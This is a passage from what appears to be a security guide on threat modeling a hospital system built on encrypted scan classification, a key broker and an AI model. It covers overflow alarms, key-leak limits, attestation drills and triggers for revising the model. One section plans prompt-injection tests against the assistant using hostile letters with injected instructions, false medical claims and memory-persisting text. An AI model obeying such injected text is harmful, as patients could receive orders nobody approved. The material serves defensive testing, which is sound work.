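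| Injected instructions | Send 300 hostile letters through the archive | No signed order without a doctor's approval; every proposal shows its source |

If none of 3,000 unaltered scans overflows, the true overflow rate is probably below 0.1%. If 5% of scans overflow, the encrypted classifier can be right on at most 95%. Some designers double the sampled ranges as a precaution. Kern and colleagues warn that this does not prevent every violation, so the team should repeat the search afterwards.

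A low overflow rate makes the rejection count much more useful. At 0.1%, a hospital would see about two rejections a week. An alarm set at ten a week would go off by chance less than once a century, provided the overflows are independent. The slow attack on a sparse key was hard to see against 15 or 16 honest rejections a day, but it adds about 16 a week and would very probably set off this alarm in its first week. A new scanner could also set it off, and the hospital would want to know about that anyway.

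The count is a backup in case the drawing misses a reaction. Bian and colleagues list two related open problems: proving which monitoring rules prevent key recovery, and designing a check that allows retries without leaking.

The identical-replies test can miss a small leak. With 10,000 replies, a measured accuracy of 51% could mean a true accuracy of 52%. At worst, one reply in 25 would then reveal the outcome completely and the rest would reveal nothing. To learn the 26,000 bits of a uniform key, the server would need at least 650,000 replies, or about six years of scans. It could learn the 1,200 bits of a sparse key in 100 days. Using uniform keys and replacing them yearly would therefore protect the key against leaks too small for this test to detect, assuming that the attacker's classifier is no better than the hospital's.

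The attestation drill has to include keys the broker has already released, because refusing a server does not remove the TLS key from its memory. Similarly, Nikon's suspension of new certificates left the installed ones in place. The team should also present a valid statement from a server that was never on the list and check that the broker refuses it.

The hostile letters should include direct instructions, false medical claims and text meant to stay in the assistant's memory. A single order signed without approval fails the test, because it means the signing code is faulty. The team can separately study whether doctors approve false proposals by adding a few to a training exercise. Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE's first scripts for imitating attacks on AI systems cover prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. The tester can switch models in these scripts, which helps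 because the hospitals have to repeat this test whenever the model changes.

### When a threat model is finished

*Threat modeling* (2020) attributes the four standard questions to Shostack, the last of which is "Did we do a good enough job?" One way to answer is to give the documents to someone who did not write them. This reviewer picks an arrow in the drawing and should be able to find the threats to it, the conditions its protection depends on, and the person responsible for each condition. Every defence should have a test result, and a named person should have accepted every remaining risk.

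Some faults show at a glance that the work isn't finished.

- The document assumes that the server is semi-honest, but nobody is responsible for checking this and nothing is in place to detect a breach.
- It excludes side channels or denial of service without giving a reason, often because the team copied the exclusion from a research paper.
- It has no date, or does not give the versions of the model, the encryption library and the attack catalogues that the team used.
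- It lists a defence for every threat and no remaining risk for any.
- The drawing contains no errors, retries or timeouts.

A finished threat model describes the system on one date. These events should reopen it:

- a hospital buys a new type of scanner, or starts to accept scans from a new clinic;
- the vendor releases a new model, or the hospitals change the encryption settings or library;
- the assistant gets a new tool, a new memory or a new underlying model;
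- a company takes on a second role, as when the cloud company also offers to host the key broker;
- the number of queries grows well beyond the figure in the attacker table;
- researchers publish an attack on a condition in the assumption list, or MITRE marks a listed technique as used in a real incident;
- a test fails, or the rejection alarm goes off.

When the team reopens the model, it only has to revise the parts that the change affects. For a new scanner, those are the overflow row, the chain that begins there and two of the tests, which is perhaps a day's work. Making sure the team hears about the change is harder. The radiology department will know about a new scanner months before the security staff do, so the hospitals could put the reminder on the purchase form.
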